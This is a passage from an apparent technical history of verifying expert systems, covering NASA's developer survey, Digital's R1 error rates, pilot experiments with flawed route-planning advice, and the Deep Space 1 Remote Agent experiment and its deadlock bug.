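The researchers then interviewed some of the respondents and found that several answers meant less than they seemed to. For example, 44 per cent had said they used structural testing, which aims to cover the system's structure. This surprised the researchers, because specialists thought such testing was hard to apply to rules. They learned that many developers had tried to write tests for the whole knowledge base, or its important parts, without measuring how many rules the tests fired.

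Nobody seemed to test rules in combination. Developers generally treated each rule as independent, although the worst errors in the backpack program came from interactions between its rules. A knowledge base of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and a test suite that fires every rule once may exercise very few of them. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents said that changing their system only occasionally made it behave unexpectedly, but developers who never test combinations would miss many of these surprises.

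Many developers thought the best way to build an expert system was to have the expert do it alone. Kelley and colleagues disagreed, because experts often cannot describe how they solve a problem and seldom know how to build complex software. An expert who works alone is also the only judge of whether the rules are right.

Several interviewees objected to written requirements because they associated them with the "waterfall" model, in which a team finishes and approves each stage before starting the next. Some thought applying it to expert systems would be disastrous. Others built a prototype first, wrote down what it should do, and tested it against that document.

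Respondents found it hard to say whether their system was a prototype or operational. One replied, "it is just a prototype but we have many users". Some teams knew that users might come to rely on an unfinished program and took steps to prevent this. Others let a prototype become the working system once somebody had "certified" it.

The interviews also showed that the table's figure for "real-time performance analysis" is unreliable. The researchers used the term to mean predicting how long a system would take to respond, but many respondents thought it meant making the system run fast enough. Few had formally analysed a strict time limit, and it is unclear whether any of their systems had one.

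### Sixteen rules that did not fit

Kelley and colleagues found 93 technical requirements for verifying and validating software in the station's documents, all written with conventional programs in mind. Merging similar requirements and removing duplicates left 50. Of these, 27 were so general, or applied so early in a project, that the type of software made no difference. Developers of knowledge-based systems could meet another seven with existing methods. The other 16 were uniquely difficult or impossible for such systems to meet.

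Nine of the 16 caused trouble mainly because of how people ran their projects. Four of these assumed something like the waterfall model. The station, for example, required developers to document and formally release every change, a heavy burden for a team that constantly revises its rules. The other five assumed that a project had detailed written requirements, which most projects lacked. The remaining seven had more to do with the programs themselves.

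Path coverage is one of these. A path is a complete route through a program's branches, and an engineer can work out the possible routes of a conventional program from its code. In a rule-based program, the inference engine determines the route while the program runs. If ten rules are ready together and none disables another, they could fire in 3,628,800 orders. The engine will use only one order for a given set of facts, but someone reading the rules cannot easily tell which.

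Another requirement was to identify the program's modules, the self-contained parts that engineers can specify, test and replace separately. Rules have no obvious module boundaries, because any rule can change a fact that another rule depends on. Without modules, engineers also struggle to link requirements to code. In the cooling-loop program, the requirement to warn the crew of a leak depends on rules 1 and 3, and on rule 3 firing before rule 2. Kelley and colleagues thought that tracing requirements to individual rules would be too difficult.

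Response time is hard to analyse for a similar reason. An engineer can find the longest time a conventional program can take by adding up the steps along its slowest route. In a rule-based program, the number of rules that fire depends on the facts, and each firing can make more rules ready, so the slowest route can't simply be read from the program's text. A controller for a space station's air supply would need a guaranteed limit on its response time.

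The station also required independent verification, which on the Shuttle had exposed errors the developers missed. But an outside team usually has to judge a knowledge base against the expert who supplied the knowledge. Kelley and colleagues doubted that verification would be feasible without that expert or with a different one. If a second expert disagrees with a rule, the team has to find out who is right.

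The last two requirements concerned ease of maintenance and ready-made components. Nobody knew how to judge whether an expert system would be easy to maintain. Conventional programmers on the station could rely on a standard language, Ada, while rule languages had no standard. The lack of a standard mattered for the backpack program, which depended on one version of CLIPS.

Kelley and colleagues advised NASA to adapt its existing rules instead of writing separate ones for knowledge-based systems, since most already applied and a system might start out rule-based and end up as conventional code. *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, an earlier NASA paper, attributes verification problems mainly to the way developers worked and argues that verification is possible if they document requirements properly. Lydiard reached a similar conclusion from a literature review in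 *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*.

This is encouraging for most software, because a team can change its practices, but less so for critical software. The requirements that did not fit include tracing, path coverage, timing and independent checks, which supply much of the evidence that the most dangerous functions need. The audit also reflects the judgement of a few engineers who read documents and did not try the 50 requirements on a real project.

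### Trying to change the practice

Over 60 per cent of developers had reported trouble with test coverage, but the survey team's interviews showed that many had never learned the available techniques, perhaps because they were experts in their own fields with little programming experience. The team therefore wrote a four-day workshop on more than 50 techniques and taught it several times at NASA. When it contacted some of the students a few weeks later, most said they had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned.

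French and colleagues then worked directly with two projects. One was the Bus Loss Smart System, which helped flight controllers spot faults in the Shuttle's electrical equipment. The same flight controller was usually the expert, the developer and the user. Controllers thought inspections cost too much and regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". They tested the system with simulated missions and about ten special cases, and considered testing finished when it passed them all.

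The team helped the controllers draft requirements, including minimum competency requirements of the kind Rushby had proposed. It also persuaded them to run simulations with at least one failure on every electrical line and to estimate the system's reliability from the errors. The team left after six to eight months, before formal testing began, and the controllers apparently did not follow the plan as well as the team had hoped.

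The other project was to decide which prototypes for the space station's control centre could become working tools. None was checked for correctness, because the station's design had changed too much by the time the prototypes were ready.

French and colleagues judged their results "only moderately successful at best". They thought they had needed more time, and that nobody in these small, fast projects had the authority to enforce a process after they left. Their experience supports the survey's account of how developers worked, but neither project got far enough to show whether better practice would have produced more reliable systems.

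### R1 after its acceptance test

*The Formative Years*, by McDermott, the main developer of Digital's R1 program for configuring computer orders, describes the test that R1 had to pass in late 1979. Digital gave R1 its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results ten orders at a time. They spent eight hours on the first order and later about an hour on each. R1 made 12 mistakes, which the developers fixed during the test. All but two concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out, and the experts were so impressed that Digital put R1 into use.

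Rushby criticises the choice of test cases. Many of the 50 orders were trivial, nobody had looked for difficult ones, and the experts disagreed about the right answers. A year later, R1 was officially in use, but a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them.

According to McDermott, the factories sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders from May to December 1980. The reports had five causes, all about equally common: wrong data about a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as typed in, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. R1's own data or rules were therefore at fault in about three-fifths of the reports, or roughly a quarter of all orders. People at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right.

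Twelve mistakes in 50 orders is also about a quarter, so the acceptance test may have predicted the later error rate better than people realised. They seem to have assumed that correcting those 12 mistakes would remove most of the others. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because orders became more complex in 1980 and factory staff may have reported different kinds of mistake. Even a perfect score on 50 typical orders would have been consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

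Some problems arose even when R1's rules worked as its developers intended. About one order in five lacked a necessary part, and R1 added it. Factory staff could not use the resulting layouts, because they assembled whatever they could from the original order and asked the customer about the rest. McDermott was shocked to learn this six months after R1 went into service. His team then made R1 configure such orders a second time, without the components that depended on the missing part.

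The second run added to computing time, which had already grown. An average order took 2.5 minutes at the end of the acceptance test, 4 minutes by June 1980 as orders became more complex, and 5 minutes with the second run. Digital could wait, but such growth would be unacceptable in a system that has to act within a fixed time.

R1 became dependable through corrections made while it was in use. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, that the staff who took over its maintenance needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon University, where McDermott worked. They could learn from R1's mistakes without much harm because an experienced editor checked each layout before technicians built the computer. McDermott warned that R1 would always make some mistakes, as human experts do, and wondered whether a large company could accept that.

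### Surveys since then

The closest recent counterpart to the Space Station survey is *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), which covers software that acts with some independence from people, in fields from spacecraft to cars. It reports a 2019 survey of 110 people, about 40 per cent of them in the space industry and 16 per cent in aviation. Forty-five per cent of respondents worked on software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

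Rules were still common. Respondents described 58 autonomous components, of which 35 per cent used rules and only 12 per cent used machine learning. They wrote requirements for most components in as much detail as for the rest of the software, and for a quarter in more detail. This looks like progress since 1990, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

Checking was less thorough. Only 56 per cent of those who answered said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, and 24 per cent said their system had gone through certification. These figures come from few people, as only 32 of the 110 answered the question about verification, and 18 of them said yes. The survey also predates the wide use of large language models, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating it.

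The researchers accept that people may misremember or exaggerate, but believe that such biases cancelled out across more than 100 respondents. Random errors would cancel out in this way, but if most developers think a little too well of their own systems, a larger sample would not remove that bias. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences, which probably favoured people interested in the subject.

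Developers know whether they wrote requirements and have little reason to pretend that they didn't, so the 52 per cent in the Space Station survey is probably not an exaggeration. They are much less able to judge how often a system is wrong, especially if they have never measured it, and they cannot report errors they have not noticed.

Newer surveys cover related questions. In August and September 2025, *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) surveyed 22 practitioners, not specifically in aerospace, about testing software that learns from data. Just over half did not know about quality attributes (the properties, such as robustness, that testers check) or had only read about them. The sample is tiny, but this gap in knowledge resembles the one that the workshop at NASA was meant to fill.

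The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025 about eight imagined uses of AI. EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports that respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and that two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses. The limits of AI's performance were among their main concerns. The survey measured how people in aviation feel about AI and provides little information about how engineers check it.

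## Experiments with pilots who were given a computer's flawed advice

Digital relied on a human editor to catch R1's mistakes, and designers of advisory programs for aircraft usually rely on a trained person to decide what to do with the program's suggestions. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call keeping a person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for a brittle program. This safeguard protects the aircraft only if the person recognises a bad suggestion. In an earlier experiment, part of Layton's doctoral research at Ohio State University, the three researchers tested whether airline pilots would do so.

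### Three versions of a route planner

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly, because storms, traffic and closed airports force changes during the flight. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a program that helps a pilot choose a new route. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the storms and the winds, either at that moment or as forecast for an hour later. A second screen compared the fuel, arrival time and distance of up to four routes.

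The researchers built three versions:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The program worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time.
- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The program also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. For this it assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain at all.

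The researchers randomly assigned thirty airline pilots to the versions of the program, ten to each. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the program, then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

Unlike an expert system such as MYCIN, the planner found its suggestions by searching the map instead of reasoning from a specialist's rules, but it was brittle in the same way. It treated the forecast as a fact and did not represent the possibility that a storm would move or grow differently.

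### A gap between two storms

The third case was a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, two minutes after take-off. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb only to 33,000 feet, so the pilot could not fly over all of them.

When the program searched for a route forecast to have no turbulence or rain, it found one to the east that ran between two large, severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notorious for changing quickly, and these two could have grown together and closed the gap. If a pilot accepted light turbulence and light rain, the program instead suggested a western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable. The weather was real, and the researchers chose the case because they knew that the automatic suggestion would be poor.

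| Version | Took the eastern route | Took another route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 | 9 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 | 7 |
| Automatic suggestions | 4 | 6 |

The pilots who received the automatic suggestion did not accept it blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of the sketching-only pilots and three of those who could ask for a route. One pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third, and took the eastern route. Afterwards he told the researchers he would have preferred to go west.

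Sketching did not prevent bad decisions either. The one sketching-only pilot who flew between the storms planned one leg at a time and never compared a whole eastern route with a whole western one. Afterwards he said the western route was clearly better. Another sketching-only pilot flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

### How much ten pilots can show

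In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report for NASA on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The difference was between one pilot and four, which is too small to support that claim.

Layton and colleagues give no significance test for that difference. If the version made no difference, and five of the 20 pilots in the sketching-only and automatic groups would have flown between the storms with either version, random assignment would still divide those five at least as unevenly as one and four about 30 per cent of the time. If the true rates are 10 and 40 per cent, researchers would need roughly 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

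Pilots also had some reason to trust the program by the third case, because its suggestions in the first two were sound. This makes the experiment more realistic, since a real planner would be right most of the time. But the results cannot separate the effect of seeing a suggestion from the effect of the program's good record.

The first case provides much stronger evidence that the design changed what pilots did. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Eighteen of the 20 who could get suggestions chose the program's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketching-only pilots chose it, and six of the other eight stayed further north in case the storms moved. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 250 experiments. The researchers thought all of these routes were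 reasonable, so the case shows that suggestions changed decisions but not that they made them worse.

### A case where the suggestions helped

In the second case, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, pilots could pass a line of storms on either side. The southern storm looked smaller, which made the southern route tempting, but the aircraft would have to fly into the wind. Going south used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer.

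Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, compared with one of the 20 who could get suggestions. This difference is less likely to be luck than the one in the storm case, since chance alone would put at least four of the five southbound pilots in the sketching-only group about 3 per cent of the time. Three of the sketching-only pilots never opened the wind map, and the researchers found that several pilots did not know how to read it. The program included the wind in its calculations, so its users did not have to consider it themselves.

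The suggestions saved some pilots a few minutes in one case and may have led others into a dangerous gap between storms in another. Four chosen cases cannot show how often each kind of situation occurs, which an airline would need to know before deciding whether the feature was worth having. The consequences also differ greatly, since a slower route wastes fuel while a route between two growing storms could injure people.

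### How early advice changes a decision

Layton and colleagues object to explaining these results as "overreliance" because the word describes what the pilots did without explaining how the program's design led them to do it. The researchers base their own explanation on what the pilots looked at and said as they worked.

In the first case, pilots who could only sketch had to build the route one leg at a time. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going east for longer. To choose, they zoomed in on the map, where they could see that the early turn passed close to the forecast storms. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storms moved further north. Pilots who were using a suggestion saw a finished route on a map of the whole country. It avoided the storms, so most of them never examined that turn.

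The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the storm case. All 30 pilots looked at the radar map, and the three groups did not clearly differ in which other displays they opened. The suggestion seems to have affected how pilots used the information more than whether they saw it. Several pilots in the automatic group examined the western route more critically than the program's route, which was already on the screen. They dismissed the western route because of turbulence alone, then returned to the program's route without asking how reliable the forecast was there.

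The researchers made a similar mistake. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but did not foresee this effect in the first case. They concluded that designers need to work through how people might think with a particular tool, one scenario at a time.

The effect also seems to depend on how many routes there are to choose from. In the fourth case, pilots had to avoid a single storm near Dallas and could reasonably pass north of it, south of it or over it. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. The researchers treated this as a possible trend at most.

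They then repeated the experiment with airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a separate report on 27 dispatchers, describes the experiment as identical in every other respect. Smith and colleagues published both sets of results together in 1997 and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can significantly affect how people assess a situation and compare solutions. The 30 pilots in that paper are the same ones as in 1994, so only the dispatchers' results are new evidence. Because dispatchers choose routes as part of their daily work, their results make it less likely that the effect comes from pilots' unfamiliarity with the task.

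### Technicians who only supplied the data

A route planner leaves the pilot free to explore, but many expert systems of the 1980s gave their users much less to do. The program asked questions, the user typed in the answers, and the program gave a conclusion. Woods (1985) argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that this design reduces a person to gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

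Woods thought the second job was harder than designers assumed. Very little was known about how well people could tell a machine's wrong answers from its right ones, or how much expertise this took. The user could also be responsible for the result without having real authority over it. If users could only accept or reject the computer's answers, some might always reject them, and others might never dare to because they would be blamed if they overruled the computer and were wrong. Woods also pointed out that people lose skills they don't practise, so a program that does all the diagnosing may gradually leave its users unable to check it.

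He gives an example from circuit design. A program that lays out a circuit may finish all but five wires and leave those to the engineer. The engineer does not know why the program put the parts where it did, so they have to think through the whole layout again.

Woods cited MYCIN's blind trial as an example of judging a program by whether its answers are usually right. No doctor in the trial had to decide whether to follow the program's advice, so the trial did not show how doctors would have treated patients with MYCIN's help. Woods wanted designers to judge the person and the program together, because a badly designed combination can do worse than the program would alone.

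Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. Its designers had given the technicians the role that Woods criticised, carrying out the tests the program specified and reporting the results. This was not enough in practice, because the program's instructions were sometimes vague, and a misunderstood step or an unexpected condition could send it down the wrong path. Technicians who formed their own ideas about the fault and used their knowledge of the device to notice when the program was on the wrong path did better than those who followed it passively, who tended to stay on that path.

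The flight planner's suggestion to the pilots was poor from the start because its model left out uncertainty, while the technicians' troubleshooting program often went wrong after something unexpected happened during the work. In both studies, people needed their own understanding of the problem to notice the failure, but the system's design gave them less reason to develop one.

### What a human check is worth

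Under US rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the outcome of a flight, however much automation is in use. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports Pritchett's concern that pilots can hand over authority to an automated system but remain responsible. One pilot in the flight-planning study liked the tool because "it's like delegating responsibility".

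Suppose that a route planner suggests a dangerous route on one flight in 10,000. If pilots reject nine out of ten of these suggestions, an aircraft flies a dangerous route once in 100,000 flights. If they reject only six out of ten, as the automatic group did in the storm case, it happens once in 25,000. Even the better rejection rate reduces the risk only tenfold, so a tool whose worst failure is catastrophic would still have to be extremely reliable by itself to come near aviation's limit of one such failure per billion flight hours.

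These rejection rates come from one difficult case and a few pilots, so they are only an illustration. Pilots would presumably reject a route straight through a storm almost every time, but human oversight is necessary because of mistakes that are less obvious. The eastern route was dangerous because it looked sensible on the forecast map that the pilot and the program both used.

A safety analyst cannot treat a pilot who has just seen the program's answer as an independent check, because the answer can influence the pilot's judgement. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and the pilot is less independent than a second programming team.

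A pilot with a storm ahead also has only a few minutes to check a plan, while controllers on the ground can often spend hours checking one before they send it to a spacecraft. According to *Human Automation Teaming*, a person supervising brittle automation is usually out of the loop when it hands over a problem it can't handle, and so has to understand the situation and solve the problem at the same time.

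### Designs that might reduce the effect

Layton and colleagues did not recommend removing the suggestions, because pilots without them often wasted time and fuel. They proposed that the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn pilots when a route passed close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. They had not tested these ideas and expected new problems. Pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

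Another approach, which designers call critiquing, is to have the person propose a solution before the program comments on it. The person then has to look at the data without first seeing a suggestion. Smith's *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists a 1999 paper in which Guerlain, Smith and others tested critiquing in an experiment. The group had also worked on the brittleness of expert systems for blood-bank laboratories. Critiquing does not remove brittleness, since a program that treats forecasts as certain would find nothing to criticise in a route between the two storms. However, the program would not suggest that route to the pilot.

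Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that users must be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to. The flight planner let pilots redirect it by changing the limits on rain and turbulence, but it did not show them that it had not accounted for the forecast's uncertainty. A line on the screen saying so, or a shaded area showing where the storms might plausibly be in an hour, would have given pilots a reason to doubt the gap.

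More recently, researchers have questioned whether programs should lead with a recommendation. In 2024, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose an airport for a diversion. The researchers compared a system that recommended airports with one that helped pilots track conditions at the surrounding airports throughout the flight. The continuous information helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of support. This fits the explanation from the flight-planning study, because these pilots had already begun to assess their options before a recommendation appeared.

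Many current proposals describe the person and the AI as a team, and European regulators now distinguish between AI that assists a person and AI that works alongside one. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that how the two are combined can significantly affect how well they perform. Pritchett thinks a system in which people and machines depend on each other is harder to design than one that works independently. Such a system is also harder to test. Engineers can run a route planner on a million simulated storms overnight, but to learn what pilots will do with its suggestions, they need to run experiments with enough pilots to tell a real effect from chance.

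## The Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a knowledge-based program called the Remote Agent carry out its own plans on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without a person approving them first. The route planner in the Ohio State experiments, by contrast, made suggestions, and a pilot decided what to do with them. NASA had launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. The Remote Agent ran for 29 hours before controllers stopped it because of a programming error, and it ran for another six hours three days later.

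The probe was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when the trial began, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a notice from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. A radio signal takes more than six minutes to travel that far. Controllers normally cope with such delays by sending a spacecraft long lists of timed commands that they have checked on the ground.

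Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) report in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* that missions like Cassini, which went to Saturn, needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people. Engineers cannot write out a response to every combination of faults in advance, so they simplify, for example by assuming only one thing will fail at a time. Muscettola and colleagues thought such shortcuts could make the software brittle. The Remote Agent would instead work out its responses on board from a model of the spacecraft, the kind of knowledge that Rushby preferred to rules of thumb for critical work.

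NASA originally intended Remote Agent to run the whole mission. In CoRecursive's interview *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret, one of the program's lead developers, recalls that four teams from three institutions worked on it and nobody was in charge of integrating their work. Integration delays helped reduce the program to a short experiment. Development cost $8 million in total.

### From a goal to a command

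*Remote Agent Experiment*, the developers' final report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes three main parts of Remote Agent. The planner turns goals into a timetable of activities. The executive turns the activities into commands for the probe's ordinary flight software and checks the results. Livingstone, the diagnostic part, works out each component's state from the commands and sensor readings.

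The planner and Livingstone each combine a general reasoning engine with a model of the spacecraft written as explicit statements. A new mission would need new models but could reuse the engines. The executive mostly follows procedures that programmers wrote.

One goal in the experiment was to spend an hour a day on navigation. The Remote Agent turned it into commands in several steps:

1. The planner's model states that navigation requires pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner asks the probe's navigation software which ones to photograph.
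2. The model also states that the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it, and that the engine must not be thrusting. The planner adds a turn towards the asteroid and schedules the thrust for another time.
3. The planner checks that everything fits into the available time and electrical power. If it does not, the planner undoes some of its choices and tries others. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.
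4. The executive splits an activity such as "take navigation pictures" into single commands, and makes sure that the camera stays on throughout.
5. Livingstone compares the readings after each command with the ones its model predicts.

If the executive switches the camera off but the sensor on the switch still reads "on", either the switch is stuck or the sensor is wrong. Livingstone looks for the most likely combination of component states that fits all the readings. If the camera has also stopped drawing current, a faulty sensor is the better explanation. If the switch is stuck, Livingstone suggests a repair, such as sending the command again. If no repair works, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft in a safe standby state, and asks the planner for a new plan that allows for the fault.

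Livingstone's model of a switch includes an "unknown" state, which fits any behaviour that the other states cannot explain. This lets Livingstone diagnose a switch failure that nobody described. MYCIN had no such state to use for the cholera patient. The unknown state helps only when the readings contradict the model.

### Simulators of rising fidelity

The developers prepared a 12-hour scenario, in which the Remote Agent would carry out a plan made on the ground, and a six-day scenario, in which it would make its own plans and run the engine. In March 1999, the mission's managers decided that the Remote Agent should not switch the camera off, because of concerns about temperature. They also limited the thrust to 12 hours. The developers replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one.

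Testing on realistic equipment was slow, because it ran no faster than the flight itself and other teams also needed it. The developers managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best simulators. They therefore ran most tests on cheaper computers that imitated the spacecraft crudely but quickly. Five of their platforms show the pattern:

| Platform | What stood in for the spacecraft | Speed | Tests |
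|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations | The developers' own simulators | 35 times real time | Fewer than 300 of the planner, for each of six versions |
| "Babybed" | The developers' own simulators | 7 times real time | More than 300, for each of six versions |
| "Papabed" | The mission's simulators and a flight-type processor | Real time | 10, once |
| "Hotbench" | Spare flight hardware and the mission's simulators | Real time | 10, for each of two versions |
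| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware and the mission's simulators | Real time | 2, on the final version |

Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years. From January 1999, a board had to approve every change to the software, because there was little time to repeat the tests after each repair. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The team often left a known error in place and kept the flight away from situations that would trigger it.

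### Deciding whether a plan is correct

The planner had about 20 inputs, such as the starting time and the length of a turn. If each had only three possible values, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations. Smith, Feather and Muscettola chose a few hundred to test, as they describe in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000). In part of their test set, every pair of values from different inputs occurred together in at least one test.

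Three settings that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values: one with everything off, and three with exactly two settings on. None of the four would reveal an error that occurs only when all three settings are on. One of the planner's real errors depended in this way on the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation session, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The testers found it by luck during other work.

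The testers also had to judge whether each plan was correct. Checking plans against the planner's own model would miss errors in the model, so they wrote a separate, shorter list of requirements, had spacecraft engineers review it in plain English, and translated it into logic. A program then checked every plan against the list, which served as a set of minimum competency requirements, like the trim limits for SRI's loading plans. The testers acknowledged that the list might be incomplete or the translation wrong. The program reported only which requirement a plan had broken, so people had to find out why. A full round of tests took nearly six working weeks.

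The planner could also fail by not finding a plan in time. The tests had assumed that turns lasted 20 minutes at most, but some took more than an hour. The two-day scenario also packed the activities closer together, leaving the planner less room to schedule them. The team discovered many of these problems only after formal testing had ended.

A fault could force the planner to restart at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The team identified 25 moments when the form of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. The tests exposed two more errors and indicated that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days. The team prepared a procedure in case this happened.

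Ben Smith and colleagues wrote afterwards that they still had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Nobody could measure how much of a planner's model a set of tests covered. Their systematic tests had found 88 per cent of the recorded errors that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the errors in the planner's engine and its connections to other software.

### Safeguards around the experiment

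The probe's ordinary fault-protection software acted as a runtime monitor. It could shut the Remote Agent down with a single command, as could controllers on the ground. The developers set the Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than this software did. If the Remote Agent did not solve a problem quickly enough, the software would end the experiment and deal with the fault itself.

The Remote Agent also controlled only part of the probe, mainly the engine, the camera, the direction the probe pointed, and some power switches. It could still have done harm by sending a bad command or using too much memory or computing time. Engineers reviewed the commands from the test runs, and a program checked them against the mission's operating rules. The team also made the Remote Agent use up memory and computing time on purpose to see what would happen.

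Since a real fault was unlikely to occur in two days, the team simulated faults by feeding the program false sensor readings while the equipment worked normally. Before the flight, the team held two rehearsals with the mission's controllers.

### The engine that stayed on

On 6 May 1999, an unrelated problem put the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. To save time, the managers skipped the 12-hour run, which they had wanted as a confidence builder, and went straight to the two-day scenario.

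The experiment started at about 11 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. The planner soon began searching its options differently than it had on the ground, which worried the team. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the probe's file of asteroids differed from the one on the simulator, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Later that day the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the on position. The Remote Agent tried to repair the switch, failed, and made a new plan in which the camera stayed on.

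At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not shut the ion engine down as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of the program and the probe were working. Controllers collected information by sending direct commands to the executive, then stopped the experiment with about 70 per cent of its objectives complete. The team had found the error by late afternoon and quickly wrote a repair.

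The mission's managers decided not to send the repair to the probe because the team had not tested it enough. Bernard and colleagues state that nobody sent it, although *Very Remote Debugging*, a popular account, describes the team fixing the running code in space. The managers instead approved a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested overnight, and accepted the small risk that the error would recur.

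JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes three more staged faults in the second run, on Friday 21 May. The Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed. It traced a wrong reading to a sensor instead of the device the sensor was measuring. When a thruster seemed to be stuck off, it switched to a different set of thrusters.

A real problem occurred in the same run when a message about the engine's state disappeared between the flight software and the Remote Agent. Without it, the Remote Agent stopped trying to start the engine, and its record of the engine no longer matched the engine's true state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run completed the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause when they wrote their report.

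### Two tasks waiting for each other

The executive ran several tasks at once by switching quickly between them. Two of these tasks took turns. Each did some work, signalled the other, and waited for a signal back. A signal could wake a task only if the task was already waiting, so the programmers gave each task a counter that rose with every signal sent to it. Before waiting, a task compared its counter with the value it had last seen, and carried on without waiting if the counter had risen.

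This fails if the computer switches tasks at exactly the wrong moment:

1. A checks its counter, sees no new signal, and decides to wait.
2. Before A begins to wait, the computer switches to B.
3. B signals A. The counter rises, but the signal wakes nobody because A is not waiting yet.
4. B starts to wait for A's next signal.
5. The computer switches back to A, which has already checked its counter and now starts to wait.

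Each task is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send, which programmers call a deadlock. On Deep Space 1, the deadlock kept the executive from reaching the step that would have shut the engine down. A would have seen the new signal if the computer had switched to B just before A checked its counter, and the signal would have woken A if the switch had come after A began to wait. The usual remedy is to put the check and the wait in a critical section, code that the other task cannot interrupt, but the programmers had left this out.

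### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told JPL that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this error. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

Even this weak limit applies only if the ground runs resembled the flight. The timing of a computer's task switches depends on what else it is doing, and most of the tests used simplified simulators. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, mentions a little over 300 hours of testing the whole system on JPL's flight testbed. With that much testing, the true rate could still have been as high as one failure in 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure in the first 20 hours, about when the team noticed the problem,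 is 18 per cent, so the failure did not require extraordinary bad luck.

Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a program with several tasks can pass a test and later fail the same test, because the tasks may run in a different order. The steps of two independent ten-step tasks can run in 184,756 different orders, and testers normally cannot control which one occurs.

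### Model checking before and after the flight

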